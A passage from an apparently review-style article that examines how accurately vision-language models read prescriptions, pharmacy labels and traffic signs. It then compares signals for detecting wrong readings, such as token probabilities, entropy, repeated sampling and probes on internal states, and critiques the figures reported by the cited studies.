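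### When doses are on separate lines

The October version also included a check meant to correct the model's numbers. It replaced the frequency and duration with values found within 50 characters of the medicine's name, a range that often extended into the next medicine's line. One printed prescription listed metformin twice a day and atorvastatin once a day. Qwen3-0.6B read both correctly, but the check found metformin's frequency near atorvastatin's name and changed atorvastatin's from "once" to "twice". In three variants of the app, this check caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines.

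Limiting the check to each medicine's own line reduced the dosing errors in the VLM version from 12 to three among 51 medicines. This fails when the instructions are on a different line from the name. On one handwritten prescription, PaddleOCR put the instructions for both medicines after the second name. In simplified form, the text was:

- Pantoprazole 40 mg
- Amoxicillin 500 mg
- once a day for 14 days
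- three times a day for 7 days

A program that takes the first instruction after "Amoxicillin" will give the patient instructions to take the antibiotic once a day for 14 days instead of three times a day for seven. Checking that the numbers appear on the page would not catch this error, just as it would not catch a value from the wrong table cell. The program needs the position of each line, which the plain text no longer contains.

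Jayaraman counted only errors in frequency and duration, so reading 500 mg as 50 mg would not have counted as a dosing error. Abdullah and Mamun removed the strength before scoring and compared only ingredients. So neither study shows how often its app gets the strength wrong.

### Printed labels in Thailand

Pharmacy labels are usually easier to read than handwriting. Thetbanthad, Sathanarugsawait and Praneetpolgrang (2025), in *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification*, compared two ways of explaining such labels to elderly patients. In the first, EasyOCR read the text and Qwen2-72B, a text-only language model, interpreted it. In the second, Qwen2-VL-72B, a VLM, worked directly from the image. Both had access to reference information about the medicines in the test, which probably made the medicines easier to identify.

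| Measure | EasyOCR and Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-VL-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct names on 100 labels | 100 | 96 |
| Factual correctness (0–1) | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness to the label and reference information (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The abstract gives the first system's accuracy as 94%, without explaining how this fits with the 100 correct names. The paper also doesn't report whether the VLM gave wrong names for the other four labels or no names at all. The reported precision of 100% doesn't show which happened, because the calculation treats all four as misses.

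Even the system that named every medicine correctly had a faithfulness score of only 0.76, so a correct name doesn't guarantee correct instructions. In a published example, the label's instructions were to take one amlodipine tablet once a day after breakfast. The first system gave the strength, frequency and timing but left out the number of tablets. The same omission would be more serious on another label in the study, for two 5 mg tablets of enalapril once a day. A patient who saw only "5 mg, once a day" could take half the prescribed dose. Thetbanthad and colleagues don't report how many doses either system got wrong.

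### Reading errors and patient harm

None of these studies measured patient harm. Abdullah and Mamun measured wrong readings and their immediate effects. At least four of the 14 interaction warnings in their simulated session were false, but no real doctor saw them and no patient's treatment changed. Jayaraman used invented prescriptions. The Dutch, Thai and Indian studies compared model output with reference answers and did not follow any patients.

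Sachin and Karthikeyan (2026) reviewed 91 studies from the wider research in *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* and also found little testing in clinics or on data from other institutions. They warn against treating accurate recognition as proof of a clinical benefit. Most of the studies are about identifying pills and packages, and only nine rely mainly on reading text or pill markings. The search terms included neither "prescription" nor "handwriting", so the review probably missed some studies of prescription readers.

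The number of wrong readings alone can't show whether a prescription-reading app makes patients safer. Pharmacists also misread handwriting, and doctors overlook interactions. An app that sometimes hides an interaction could still prevent harm if it caught many more that doctors would have missed. A trial would have to compare medication errors and harmful reactions in clinics with and without the app.

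## Reading road signs

A self-driving car has only seconds to act on a road sign, and usually nobody checks its reading first, whereas a doctor may notice a wrong medicine name before the patient takes anything. Average accuracy weights every misread sign equally, but the harm depends on which sign the car mistakes it for. A car that reads a limit of 20 as 70 may speed up outside a school, but one that mistakes a school-crossing sign for a pedestrian-crossing sign will probably slow down anyway.

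### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) gives each possible confusion between signs a severity score of 0 if it is harmless, 1 if it has minor effects and 10 if it could cause a serious accident. The table applies these scores to two invented classifiers that each read 1,000 signs.

| True sign | Read as | Cost per error | Errors by A | Errors by B |
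| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit 20 | Limit 70 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Limit 60 | General danger | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Pedestrian crossing | School crossing | 0 | 2 | 15 |

Both classifiers make 20 errors, so both are 98% accurate. Their expected cost per sign is

expected cost = Σ P × S,

where P is the share of all signs on which the classifier makes a particular confusion, S is the cost of that confusion, and Σ adds up the results for all confusions. For A, this is (15 × 10 + 3 × 1) / 1,000, or 0.153. For B, it is (1 × 10 + 4 × 1) / 1,000, or 0.014. A is about 11 times as dangerous as B.

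The result depends on the costs, and some of those that Gao and colleagues chose are questionable. They give a cost of 0 to reading a stop sign as "go right", although the car might then enter a junction without stopping. They also treat misreading 120 as 60 and misreading 60 as 120 as equally severe. Sudden braking can cause a crash, but the two mistakes seem unlikely to be equally dangerous. The P values come from test photographs, so they would be wrong for a city where 20 limits are more common than in those photographs.

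### Giving safer models more votes

Gao and colleagues used these costs to combine three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, none of which is a VLM. Each classifier gives a probability to every type of sign in GTSRB, a German collection. The team measured each classifier's expected cost on half of the test images, then gave it a weight inversely proportional to that cost. The weights were 0.573 for EfficientNetB0, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.126 for AlexNet.

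The system multiplies each model's probabilities by its weight, adds them up and picks the sign with the highest total. Suppose the true limit is 20 and the models give these probabilities:

| Model | Limit 20 | Limit 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A plain average gives 0.42 for 20 and 0.58 for 70, so the car would read the sign as 70. The weighted average gives 0.51 for 20 and 0.49 for 70, because it gives little weight to AlexNet's confident mistake.

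The team also tried a simpler version, in which each model's whole weight goes to the sign it scores highest. This is pointless with these weights, because EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the total, so its top-scoring sign is always chosen.

These are results on 6,315 GTSRB images. The last column adds up the costs of all the errors.

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Total cost |
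| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.16% | 16 | 25 | 185 |
| Plain average | 98.34% | 15 | 52 | 202 |
| Average weighted by risk | 98.35% | 14 | 28 | 168 |
| Average with GPT-4o's weights | 98.61% | 14 | 45 | 185 |

The plain average and the risk-weighted one were almost equally accurate, but the plain average's errors carried 20% more risk when weighted by severity. The most accurate system was no safer than EfficientNetB0 alone. In that system, GPT-4o only proposed weights after receiving tables of the models' errors and their severity, and did not read any signs.

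The gain from voting was small. It removed two of EfficientNetB0's 16 severe errors here, and six of 17 when the team divided the same images differently. Either reduction could be due to chance. On a second collection, of Arabic signs, EfficientNetB0 made no severe errors even without voting.

The vote helped more against images that the team had altered to fool the classifiers. Under one strong attack, EfficientNetB0 made 118 severe errors, while the risk-weighted vote made 48. The vote still misread 38% of the signs. Gao and colleagues don't explain which model the attack targeted when they tested the vote, so a better-aimed attack might do more damage.

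Each model also keeps the same weight whatever signs it is choosing between. If the weighted average had been 0.45 for 20 and 0.55 for 70, the system would have picked 70. A system that minimised expected loss could choose differently. Suppose wrongly acting on 70 has a loss of 10 and wrongly acting on 20 has a loss of 1. The expected loss would be 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 for acting on 70 and 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for acting on 20, so the car should obey the lower limit until it gets a better view. If both mistakes had a loss of 10, the system would still pick 70, so the decision depends heavily on the losses chosen.

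### A benchmark of a million signs

Much larger tests of sign reading report only the average. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged public datasets and other online images from around the world into a collection called TS-1M. Its 1,267,558 images cover 454 categories and include about 293,000 copies that the team rotated, brightened or blurred. Each image is a crop of a single sign, so the models don't have to find the sign first.

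The team compared 15 vision-only models with four VLMs. The vision-only models included ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, conventional classifiers with one output per category. The team retrained them completely on the signs. The VLMs CLIP and BLIP instead choose among the 454 category names, and BLIP re-examines its 50 best candidates before choosing.

Only BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 generate their answers as text. The team left BLIP-2's vision encoder unchanged and trained only LLaVA's projector, so neither model's encoder could adapt to road signs. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the category name.

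These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent:

| Model | All signs | Rare signs | Small signs | New source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 95.33 | 92.91 | 93.13 | 93.51 |
| BLIP | 94.48 | 88.21 | 91.75 | 89.97 |
| BLIP-2 | 94.32 | 87.15 | 89.31 | 89.99 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.28 | 87.84 | 90.88 | 91.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.06 | 86.55 | 89.26 | 90.41 |
| ResNet50 | 92.60 | 83.81 | 87.68 | 89.00 |

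Rare signs have fewer than 40 test images, which means fewer than about 180 training images. Small signs are crops of less than 30 by 30 pixels, so their column measures the effect of distance rather than of rain or glare. For the last column, the team tested the models on each of ten datasets after training them without that dataset and usually without any images from its region.

Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that VLMs set the highest standard holds mainly for CLIP. LLaVA and BLIP-2, the two models that generate text, did worse than ConvNeXt on rare signs, small signs and new sources. On a high-end graphics card, LLaVA read only eight signs a second and BLIP-2 four, compared with 254 for ConvNeXt and 294 for CLIP. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 3.5 metres in the time LLaVA needs to read one sign.

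The team suggests that CLIP does well on small signs because its knowledge of language compensates for missing visual detail. They acknowledge elsewhere that CLIP's design and earlier training could also explain its lead. If they are right about language, that knowledge might help CLIP read a blurred stop sign but not the first digit of a speed limit.

TS-1M keeps different speed limits in separate categories, so it could be used to measure how often a model mistakes 20 for 70, but the team doesn't report this. The errors behind CLIP's 4.67% error rate could therefore be mostly harmless or mostly dangerous. Checking CLIP's answers against a list of valid signs would catch none of these errors, because CLIP, like the Bangladeshi medicine app, can name only valid entries.

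The scores apply to models trained on these signs. Without that training, CLIP got 6.6% right, LLaVA 10.6% and BLIP 14.3%. All four VLMs are old, and a current general-purpose model would presumably do much better without training on these signs.

Adding descriptions of the scene and the traffic rules to the prompt also lowered LLaVA's accuracy, from 94.1% to 83.7%, when it had trained without them. LLaVA reached 97.0%, the highest score in the study, after training that included the descriptions. Zhao and colleagues say they did not use the correct answers to choose the descriptions, but they don't explain how they chose them. The 97.0% score needs an independent check because a description of the right rule could reveal the answer.

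### The Mapillary test

In *Mapillary Vistas Validation for Fine-Grained Traffic Signs*, Garg and Aich (2025) tested somewhat newer VLMs, versions of InternVL-3 and Gemma-3, without any extra training. Experts sorted the signs in 2,000 street photographs from the Mapillary Vistas collection into 11 groups, such as stop, yield and speed limit, and the VLMs had to choose a group for each sign.

The main competitor was DINOv2, a vision-only model that learned from images without labels. It turns a sign into a vector, and the system gives the sign the label of the most similar image in a labelled bank drawn from other datasets. DINOv2 scored 48.4%. The best VLM, the 9-billion-parameter InternVL-3, scored 46.8%, and the best Gemma-3 model scored 42.8%.

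DINOv2 beat the VLMs by only 1.6 points on signs, although Garg and Aich say it significantly outperforms them. DINOv2 also had labelled signs to compare with, while the VLMs had only the names of the groups. The instructions asked for a one-word answer even though some names, such as "do not enter", have several words, which may have lowered the VLMs' scores by a few points. The gap was much larger for vehicles in the same photographs, where DINOv2 led by 93.5% to 80.4%.

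Two conventional classifiers that the team trained on other datasets scored only 27% and 31%, well below the best VLMs, so the test gives no reason to prefer vision-only models in general. The low scores probably have more to do with the images, the groups or the training data. An unfamiliar source can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' ResNet50 scored 85% on a different Mapillary collection that it had not trained on.

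Showing a VLM the whole street with a red box around the sign made it much less accurate than showing it only the sign. InternVL-3's score fell from 46.8% to 28.3%. The sign takes up a small part of the street photograph, as the emblems did in the tests of altered car logos. Scores on cropped signs may therefore greatly overstate how accurately a VLM reads signs in a full camera image.

### Missed signs and imaginary trams

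A car can also fail to notice a sign at all. If it misses a 20 sign, it may simply continue at its old speed. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, propose a measure for such omissions and another for wrong judgements about safety:

critical omission rate = images in which the model leaves out at least one critical object / all images

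safety misinterpretation rate = images in which it gives a wrong or unusable answer about safety / all images

Critical objects include pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs. If an image shows a pedestrian and a stop sign but the model mentions only the pedestrian, the image counts as an omission. For the second measure, the model has to say whether it is safe to proceed.

Cheng and Li tested CLIP, a similar model called SigLIP, and Qwen2-VL on street photographs, both clean and after darkening, blurring or partly covering them. Even on the clean images, the omission rates were 94% for CLIP, 92% for SigLIP and 72% for Qwen2-VL. CLIP and SigLIP could list only a fixed number of objects, so some of their omissions may have been unavoidable.

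Degrading the photographs had no consistent effect. Qwen2-VL's omission rate rose to 86% with the strongest blur but fell to 62% in moderate darkness. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 photographs per condition, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

Qwen2-VL's safety misinterpretation rate was 100% on clean images, but the scoring software could extract a yes or no from only 4% of the model's answers and counted all the others as failures. The measure also gives equal weight to stopping on a clear road and driving towards a pedestrian, the same problem as counting all sign errors equally.

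Neither measure checks whether the model reads a sign correctly. If a model mentions "a speed limit sign showing 70" when the sign shows 20, the error does not count as an omission because the model mentioned the sign.

Other driving tests have the opposite problem of counting hallucinations that have nothing to do with reading. In one example from *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026), MiniCPM-o-2.6 reported a tram on a rainy street where there was none. *Drive-P2D* (2026) separates hallucinations from errors of logic, such as seeing a red light correctly and deciding to drive on. But its hallucination label covers both invented objects and invented attributes, so an imaginary tram and a misread speed limit could be counted together. A lower hallucination rate on such a test might come entirely from fewer invented objects,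 with no improvement in reading signs.

### From photographs to a moving car

All of these tests used still images, and no car acted on the answers. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues (2025) instead worked with two driving systems based on language models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in the CARLA simulator. Each decision changed where the simulated car went and what its sensors picked up next.

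The team added a separate recogniser for traffic lights and signs, which passes its results to the language model as text. Driving performance improved by up to 14% for LMDrive and 7% for BEVDriver, and both committed fewer light and sign violations. The overall gain combines lights and signs, so it doesn't show how much came from better sign reading. The design also depends on the recogniser's accuracy. If the recogniser output "speed limit 70" at a 20 sign, the language model would receive a clear but false statement.

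Zhao and colleagues tested their models by driving a vehicle with cameras and laser scanners along a 1.4 km route on a university campus. CLIP, trained on TS-1M, named the category of each sign. LLaVA received the picture of the sign and a short description of the road, and wrote out the traffic rule. The system then placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map.

The team published the category and rule for each of the 34 signs but no accuracy figure. Some of LLaVA's rules were incomplete. At least two parking signs had Chinese text telling drivers to park with the front of the car facing out, but LLaVA wrote only that parking was permitted in the marked area.

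The readings went into the map and did not control the car, so the trial provides no evidence about driving safety. The map also lists only the signs the system registered. To find the omission rate, someone would have to drive the same route and count the signs missing from the map.

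## Signals that a reading is wrong

A system can look for signs of a wrong reading in the answer, the image or the model. The main candidates are token probabilities, the model's rating of its answer, agreement between repeated answers, attention to the image, and small classifiers that use the model's internal states. The best of these detect errors much better than guessing, but many of the readings that pass these checks are still wrong.

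### How an average hides a doubtful digit

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. For an answer whose n tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Yao and colleagues calculate

s = exp((log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

This is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the probabilities. Unlike the product, it doesn't fall just because an answer is long.

Suppose a model transcribes a line from a prescription in ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.99, but the first digit of the dose has only 0.55 because it could be a 7 or a 1. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 0.93, which looks safe, but their product (0.99⁹ × 0.55) is about 0.50, so by the model's estimate the whole line has only a 50% chance of being right.

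Using the lowest token probability instead of the average would expose the digit. But it would also flag many correct pages, because a full page nearly always has at least one uncertain token, perhaps only a comma.

Token probabilities also don't reveal errors that the model makes confidently. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) reports a test of a model that reads old Nepali manuscripts. The test compared the probability of each chosen token with that of the runner-up. Only 236 of the 941 wrong tokens, or 25%, counted as low-confidence. For 127 of those, the right token was among the model's top three, so a person could have picked it from a short list. The other 705 wrong tokens did not count as low-confidence. The motel calculation shows how this can happen.

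### Finding the doubtful passage

In Kaltchenko (2025), in *Entropy Heat-Mapping*, the aim is to show a proofreader where a transcription is likely to be wrong. The method calculates the entropy of the model's choice at each token, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The sum covers all the tokens the model could have written at that point. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens each have half. A choice between "7" at 0.55 and "1" at 0.45 has an entropy of 0.99. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy would be 0.08. GPT-4o's interface returns only the most likely tokens, so Kaltchenko requests the top five or ten and treats all the others as a single token. This can make the entropy too low but never too high.

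A window of W tokens then slides along the text, one token at a time, and the average entropy in each position is

Aᵢ = (Hᵢ + Hᵢ₊₁ + … + Hᵢ₊W₋₁) / W.

If the other nine tokens in a ten-token window are near-certain, the doubtful digit raises the average entropy from 0.08 to 0.17. Over a 400-token page, it would raise the average only from 0.081 to 0.083.

Kaltchenko tested entropy as a signal of transcription errors on 12 scanned pages with mathematical formulas, each at three resolutions (36 images). GPT-4o transcribed them, and the software highlighted the three ten-token windows with the highest entropy. Three graduate students marked the errors.

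The paper reports that the "vast majority" of errors fell in the highlighted windows but gives no hit rate. The students could see the highlighting and often skipped the rest of the text, where they could easily have missed errors the model made confidently. This probably made the method look better than it is. The students also found false alarms, often in punctuation near formulas, where the model had been uncertain but right.

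Many of the errors described involved lookalike symbols, such as a Greek ρ read as a "p", or marks that vanished at low resolution. Unclear pixels tend to split the probability between several tokens, so high entropy should be a good signal of recognition errors. But a hallucinated reading may not raise the entropy at all if the language prior makes that reading very likely.

### Asking the model

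Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. Yao and colleagues had each model rate from 1 to 5 how likely its answer was to be correct. They also tried telling the model beforehand to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The score for this second method is simply

s = 0 if the answer contains "I don't know", and 1 otherwise.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never declined to answer a question in any of the four datasets, although more than half of its answers were wrong on three of them. Confidence ratings were not much more reliable. Vo and colleagues found similar overconfidence when models rated their answers about altered pictures.

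### Reading the image again

If a model gives different answers to the same question, at least some of them must be wrong. Self-consistency uses this as a signal. The model answers k more times with some randomness, and Yao and colleagues average the similarity between the original answer a and each new one:

s = (CA(a, a₁) + … + CA(a, aₖ)) / k.

CA is character accuracy, the share of characters that match. They used five samples.

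For a dose, this average has the same weakness as average token probability. Suppose the original answer is "70 mg", and the five new ones are "70 mg" three times and "10 mg" twice. "10 mg" matches four of the five characters, so the score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 5, or 0.92. That is only 0.08 below a perfect score, even though two of the five new readings gave a different dose. Counting only exact matches would give 0.6.

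Repeated samples can also share a mistake, because they are drawn from the same probabilities. If a model gives "MOTEL" a probability of 87% when the word on the sign is spelled "MMOTEL", five samples will all be "MOTEL" about half the time (0.87⁵), and at least three will be "MOTEL" 98% of the time.

Asking a second model should help detect errors when its priors differ from the first model's. On the damaged Uruguayan pages, for example, different VLMs filled the same illegible patch with different words. The review *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that repeated sampling may be close to its limit and that even a weaker second model adds useful information.

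*Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agreement between two models indicates transcription quality, using 1,000 PDF pages whose transcriptions people had graded. A second model transcribed each page, and software measured how closely the two transcriptions agreed. The F1 score for matching the human grades was 48 to 51 out of 100, depending on the second model. When the same second models instead graded the first transcription by looking at the page, they scored 36 to 40. But direct grading was better at identifying the best pages for two of the three models, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B.

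The formula in *Consensus Entropy* doesn't quite match the paper's description of it. In the worked example, three outputs that nearly agree have an entropy of 1.09. The same calculation gives 1.10 for three identical outputs, which are supposed to score 0. The experiments presumably used code that handles this differently.

Different models can also agree on a wrong answer if they have all learned the same expectation, as they did when counting the points on the altered car emblem.

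### Whether the answer depends on the image

A hallucinated answer might draw less on the image than a correct one. The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) adds up the attention that the first token of the answer pays to the image:

s = Σ over layers of (1/H) × Σ over heads of Σ over image tokens of A.

H is the number of attention heads, which are separate attention calculations within a layer, and A is the attention weight on one image token. If a layer has two heads that put 0.3 and 0.5 of their attention on the image, that layer adds their average, 0.4, to the score. The sum covers only the middle layers.

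This is a crude measure of reading. The first token of the answer "Take 10 mg" is "Take", which contains no information about the dose. A model can also attend closely to a smudged 1 and still read it as a 7, just as Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote some scrambled words despite attending to them more.

A related method, Contextual Lens, compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with those for each part of the image and uses the highest similarity as its score. If no part of the image matches closely, the model may have invented the answer.

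Karamolegkou and colleagues used a more direct test, comparing token probabilities with and without the image. They call the difference "image gain". In Arabic, plausible wrong words had a lower median image gain than lookalike errors in all three models they analysed, but the Greek results differed between models. A reading with high image gain can still be wrong. When the models wrote Latin letters in place of Greek ones, the wrong letters depended heavily on the image, presumably because many of the letters look alike. The test also requires a second run without the image, which the team could do for only three of its five VLMs.

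How much an answer depends on the image may reveal errors that token probability misses. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the fifth of answers that were least sensitive to the image. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about figures and other images, for most models 25% to 30% of these answers were wrong despite above-median confidence. On POPE, which asks about objects, the figure was 5% to 15%. Neither benchmark tests transcription.

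### Training a probe to recognise errors

Instead of choosing a formula in advance, Yao and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers like the one that Li and colleagues used to predict invented logo text. They first had a VLM answer thousands of questions with known answers, then scored each answer as right, wrong or partly right. From each run they saved two kinds of internal data:

- **Hidden states.** These are the vectors that represent each token at each layer. The team averaged them over the answer's tokens, which gives one vector per layer.
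- **Attention patterns.** These are the weights from the answer's tokens to the input. In the most successful version, the team averaged them over the image tokens, which gives one number per head in each layer.

For hidden states, they trained a separate probe on each layer to predict whether the answer was correct, then combined the predictions of the five probes that did best on a validation set by vote. For attention, they trained a single probe on the numbers from all layers.

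On three of the four datasets, the hidden-state probes worked best in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20 to 30 in Gemma3-12B. Token probabilities come from the final layer, so they may miss some of the information these probes use.

The probe accepts or rejects the answer as a whole. If the answer is a full address, a rejection doesn't show which digit to check, and averaging over the tokens may weaken the signal from a single wrong one.

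### Results on four benchmarks

Yao and colleagues published their comparison in November 2025, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, both old by late 2026. The largest of the four datasets was OCRBench v2, with 10,000 questions about text in images. SEED-Bench-2-Plus covers charts, maps and web pages, HierText covers photographs and documents, and EgoTextVQA covers video. They split each dataset's questions into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

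The evaluation used four metrics. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. A signal lets through five of the right answers and one wrong one, and withholds the other right answer and the other three wrong ones.

| Metric | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective reliability | (right answers given − wrong answers given) / all questions | (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4 |
| Abstention accuracy | (right answers given + wrong answers withheld) / all questions | (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8 |
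| Reliable accuracy | right answers given / all answers given | 5 / 6 = 0.83 |
| Abstention precision | wrong answers withheld / all answers withheld | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |

These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OCRBench v2. The last column is not in the paper but follows from the other figures.

| Signal | Effective reliability | Abstention accuracy | Reliable accuracy | Abstention precision | Questions answered |
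| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.108 | 0.665 | 0.732 | 0.645 | 23% |
| Stated confidence | 0.035 | 0.592 | 0.560 | 0.606 | 29% |
| Repeated samples | 0.120 | 0.677 | 0.868 | 0.640 | 16% |
| "I don't know" | −0.164 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 1.000 | about 100% |
| Attention to the image (SVAR) | 0.030 | 0.587 | 0.550 | 0.604 | 30% |
| Trained VLM judge | 0.211 | 0.768 | 0.755 | 0.777 | 41% |
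| Attention probe | 0.210 | 0.768 | 0.760 | 0.772 | 40% |
| Hidden-state probes | 0.231 | 0.789 | 0.781 | 0.794 | 41% |

Withholding every answer would have given an abstention accuracy of 0.557, because the model got more than half of the questions wrong. A score of 0.592 is therefore only a small improvement, and stated confidence and SVAR were hardly better than never answering. The perfect precision for "I don't know" means little because the model almost never said it.

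The hidden-state probes did best overall, but 22% of the answers they accepted were wrong. Repeated sampling had a lower error rate, 13%, because it accepted only 16% of the answers. A stricter cutoff for the probes might have matched that rate, but the paper doesn't test one.

The trained judge is a VLM that the team fine-tuned to classify answers as correct or incorrect. It performed nearly as well as the probes and beat them on one dataset, HierText, when used with Qwen. The probes' main advantage is that they need less compute, because they are small and use data the VLM has already produced.

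Yao and colleagues report that the hidden-state probes improved abstention accuracy by a relative 7.6% over the best baseline, but the published scores give a somewhat smaller gain. Averaged over both models and all four datasets, the probes scored 0.738 and the judge 0.694, a relative gain of 6.3%, or 4.4 percentage points.

Some of the other comparisons are less reliable. Abstention accuracy minus effective reliability always equals the model's error rate when it answers everything (0.8 − 0.4 in the example). On SEED-Bench-2-Plus, the difference is 0.498 for token probability, stated confidence and repeated samples, but 0.421 for the probes and the judge. HierText has a similar mismatch. The signals must have been tested on different answers or questions, so their scores on these two datasets are not directly comparable. The probes can still be compared with the judge.

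### Video and unfamiliar questions

On questions about video clips of outdoor driving, the hidden-state probes had an abstention accuracy of 0.738 with Qwen and 0.647 with Gemma. The best methods other than the team's own probes were token probability with Qwen (0.681) and repeated sampling with Gemma (0.608). Yao and colleagues say that only their method gave meaningful results on video. This claim is too strong for Gemma, because repeated sampling also beat the 0.505 that always answering would have scored. With either model, about a third of the answers that the probes accepted were wrong, which is far too many for use in a car.

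Probes trained on HierText also detected problems they hadn't been trained on, such as text behind white boxes and questions about text that doesn't exist, with an average abstention accuracy of 0.825. This was higher than on ordinary HierText questions. But nearly every answer about covered or missing text must have been wrong, so a probe that rejected every answer would also have scored well, and the result should be compared with that baseline.

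Transferring the probes to a different dataset was harder. Qwen's hidden-state probes trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus scored 0.763 on that dataset but only 0.501 on OCRBench v2, worse than withholding every answer. Probes trained on the larger and more varied OCRBench v2 did better, scoring 0.654 to 0.680 on the other three datasets.

Yao and colleagues report that attention probes trained on OCRBench v2 slightly beat repeated sampling on the other datasets. But with Gemma, the probes' average leaves out the video set, where repeated sampling did worst. On the two datasets that both averages include, repeated sampling scored 0.75 and the attention probes 0.70. Repeated sampling may therefore be the safer choice for a company with no labelled errors from its own documents, although it takes several times as much computation per answer.

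### When only the answer is available

Probes need the model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't provide. Many interfaces also hide token probabilities. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) compares nine general methods for measuring a model's uncertainty, five of which can't be used on closed models for this reason.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an old model whose interface does return token probabilities. GPT-4o extracted fields such as dates and tax numbers from invoices and got 26.6% of the 267 test fields wrong. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

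| Signal | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 |
| Average token probability | 0.705 |
| Five repeated samples | 0.744 |
| Classifier using OCR evidence | 0.896 |
| Classifier using all signals | 0.928 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the three simple signals accepted nearly everything. The classifiers were trained on 1,072 labelled fields. The OCR evidence included whether separate OCR software found the same value on the page and how clearly it could read that area. Kumar argues that this evidence works because extraction errors often come from poor source material, which a model can transcribe wrongly with high confidence.

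The full system also compares the answers to two kinds of request. One asks GPT-4o for each field by name, which tends to produce values for fields that aren't there. The other asks it to list whatever it finds, which tends to miss inconspicuous fields. A value that appears only in the first answer is therefore suspicious. Comparing the two answers is more informative than repeating one request because the requests tend to fail in different ways.

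Kumar also claims 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts 80% of the fields, but this is impossible. GPT-4o got only 73.4% of the fields right, so even if the system accepted every correct field, its accuracy would be 73.4/80, or about 92%.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They trained a small VLM on questions, images and answers from seven models to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. On 1,953 new answers, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' stated confidence. On answers from thirteen models not used in training, its AUROC averaged 0.814.

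These results may not carry over to transcription. The 20 benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, science and charts, where a mistake in the reasoning can reveal that an answer is wrong. A misread "15 mg" contains no reasoning to check. The estimator's input could also include the name of the benchmark, which a real system would not have. Without the names of the benchmark and the answering model, its AUROC was 0.813.

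Researchers can also use an open model's internal states to check the output of a closed model, whose own states are unavailable. *VERDICT* (P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to extract values from business documents, then gave the values and the page to Qwen3-VL-4B, which marked where each value appeared. A small classifier used Qwen's internal states to estimate whether Gemini's value was right and, separately, whether the marked location was right. The location also shows a reviewer where to check.

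On familiar types of document, Qwen's internal states raised the AUROC for detecting errors in Gemini's values to 0.914, from 0.730 with Qwen's token probabilities alone. On two new types of form, the AUROC with internal states was 0.543 for notices of large shareholdings, which is close to guessing, and 0.795 for registrations of foreign agents.

Labelling about 120 fields from a new type of form recovered much of the loss in judging locations. In a version the team had fine-tuned to find values, the AUROC for locations rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the shareholding notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. The team doesn't report a similar recovery for the values themselves. As with Gemini, the results for Claude Haiku 4.5's extractions were good on familiar documents and worse on new forms.

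It is unclear how many of the detected errors were misreadings. P M and colleagues counted a value as wrong if it differed from the reference in anything but capitalization and spacing, so a correctly read date in a different format would have counted as an error. They also found too few invented values to study them separately.

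## Rules for accepting, refusing or checking a reading

An error signal ranks readings by trustworthiness, but someone still has to choose a cutoff and decide what happens to the readings below it. The system can refuse them, ask for a new photograph or pass them to another reader. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of refusing to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who weighed errors against rejections. Chow had already written about character recognition in 1957.

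### Selective risk and coverage

Selective risk is the error rate among the readings a system accepts:

selective risk = wrong readings accepted / all readings accepted.

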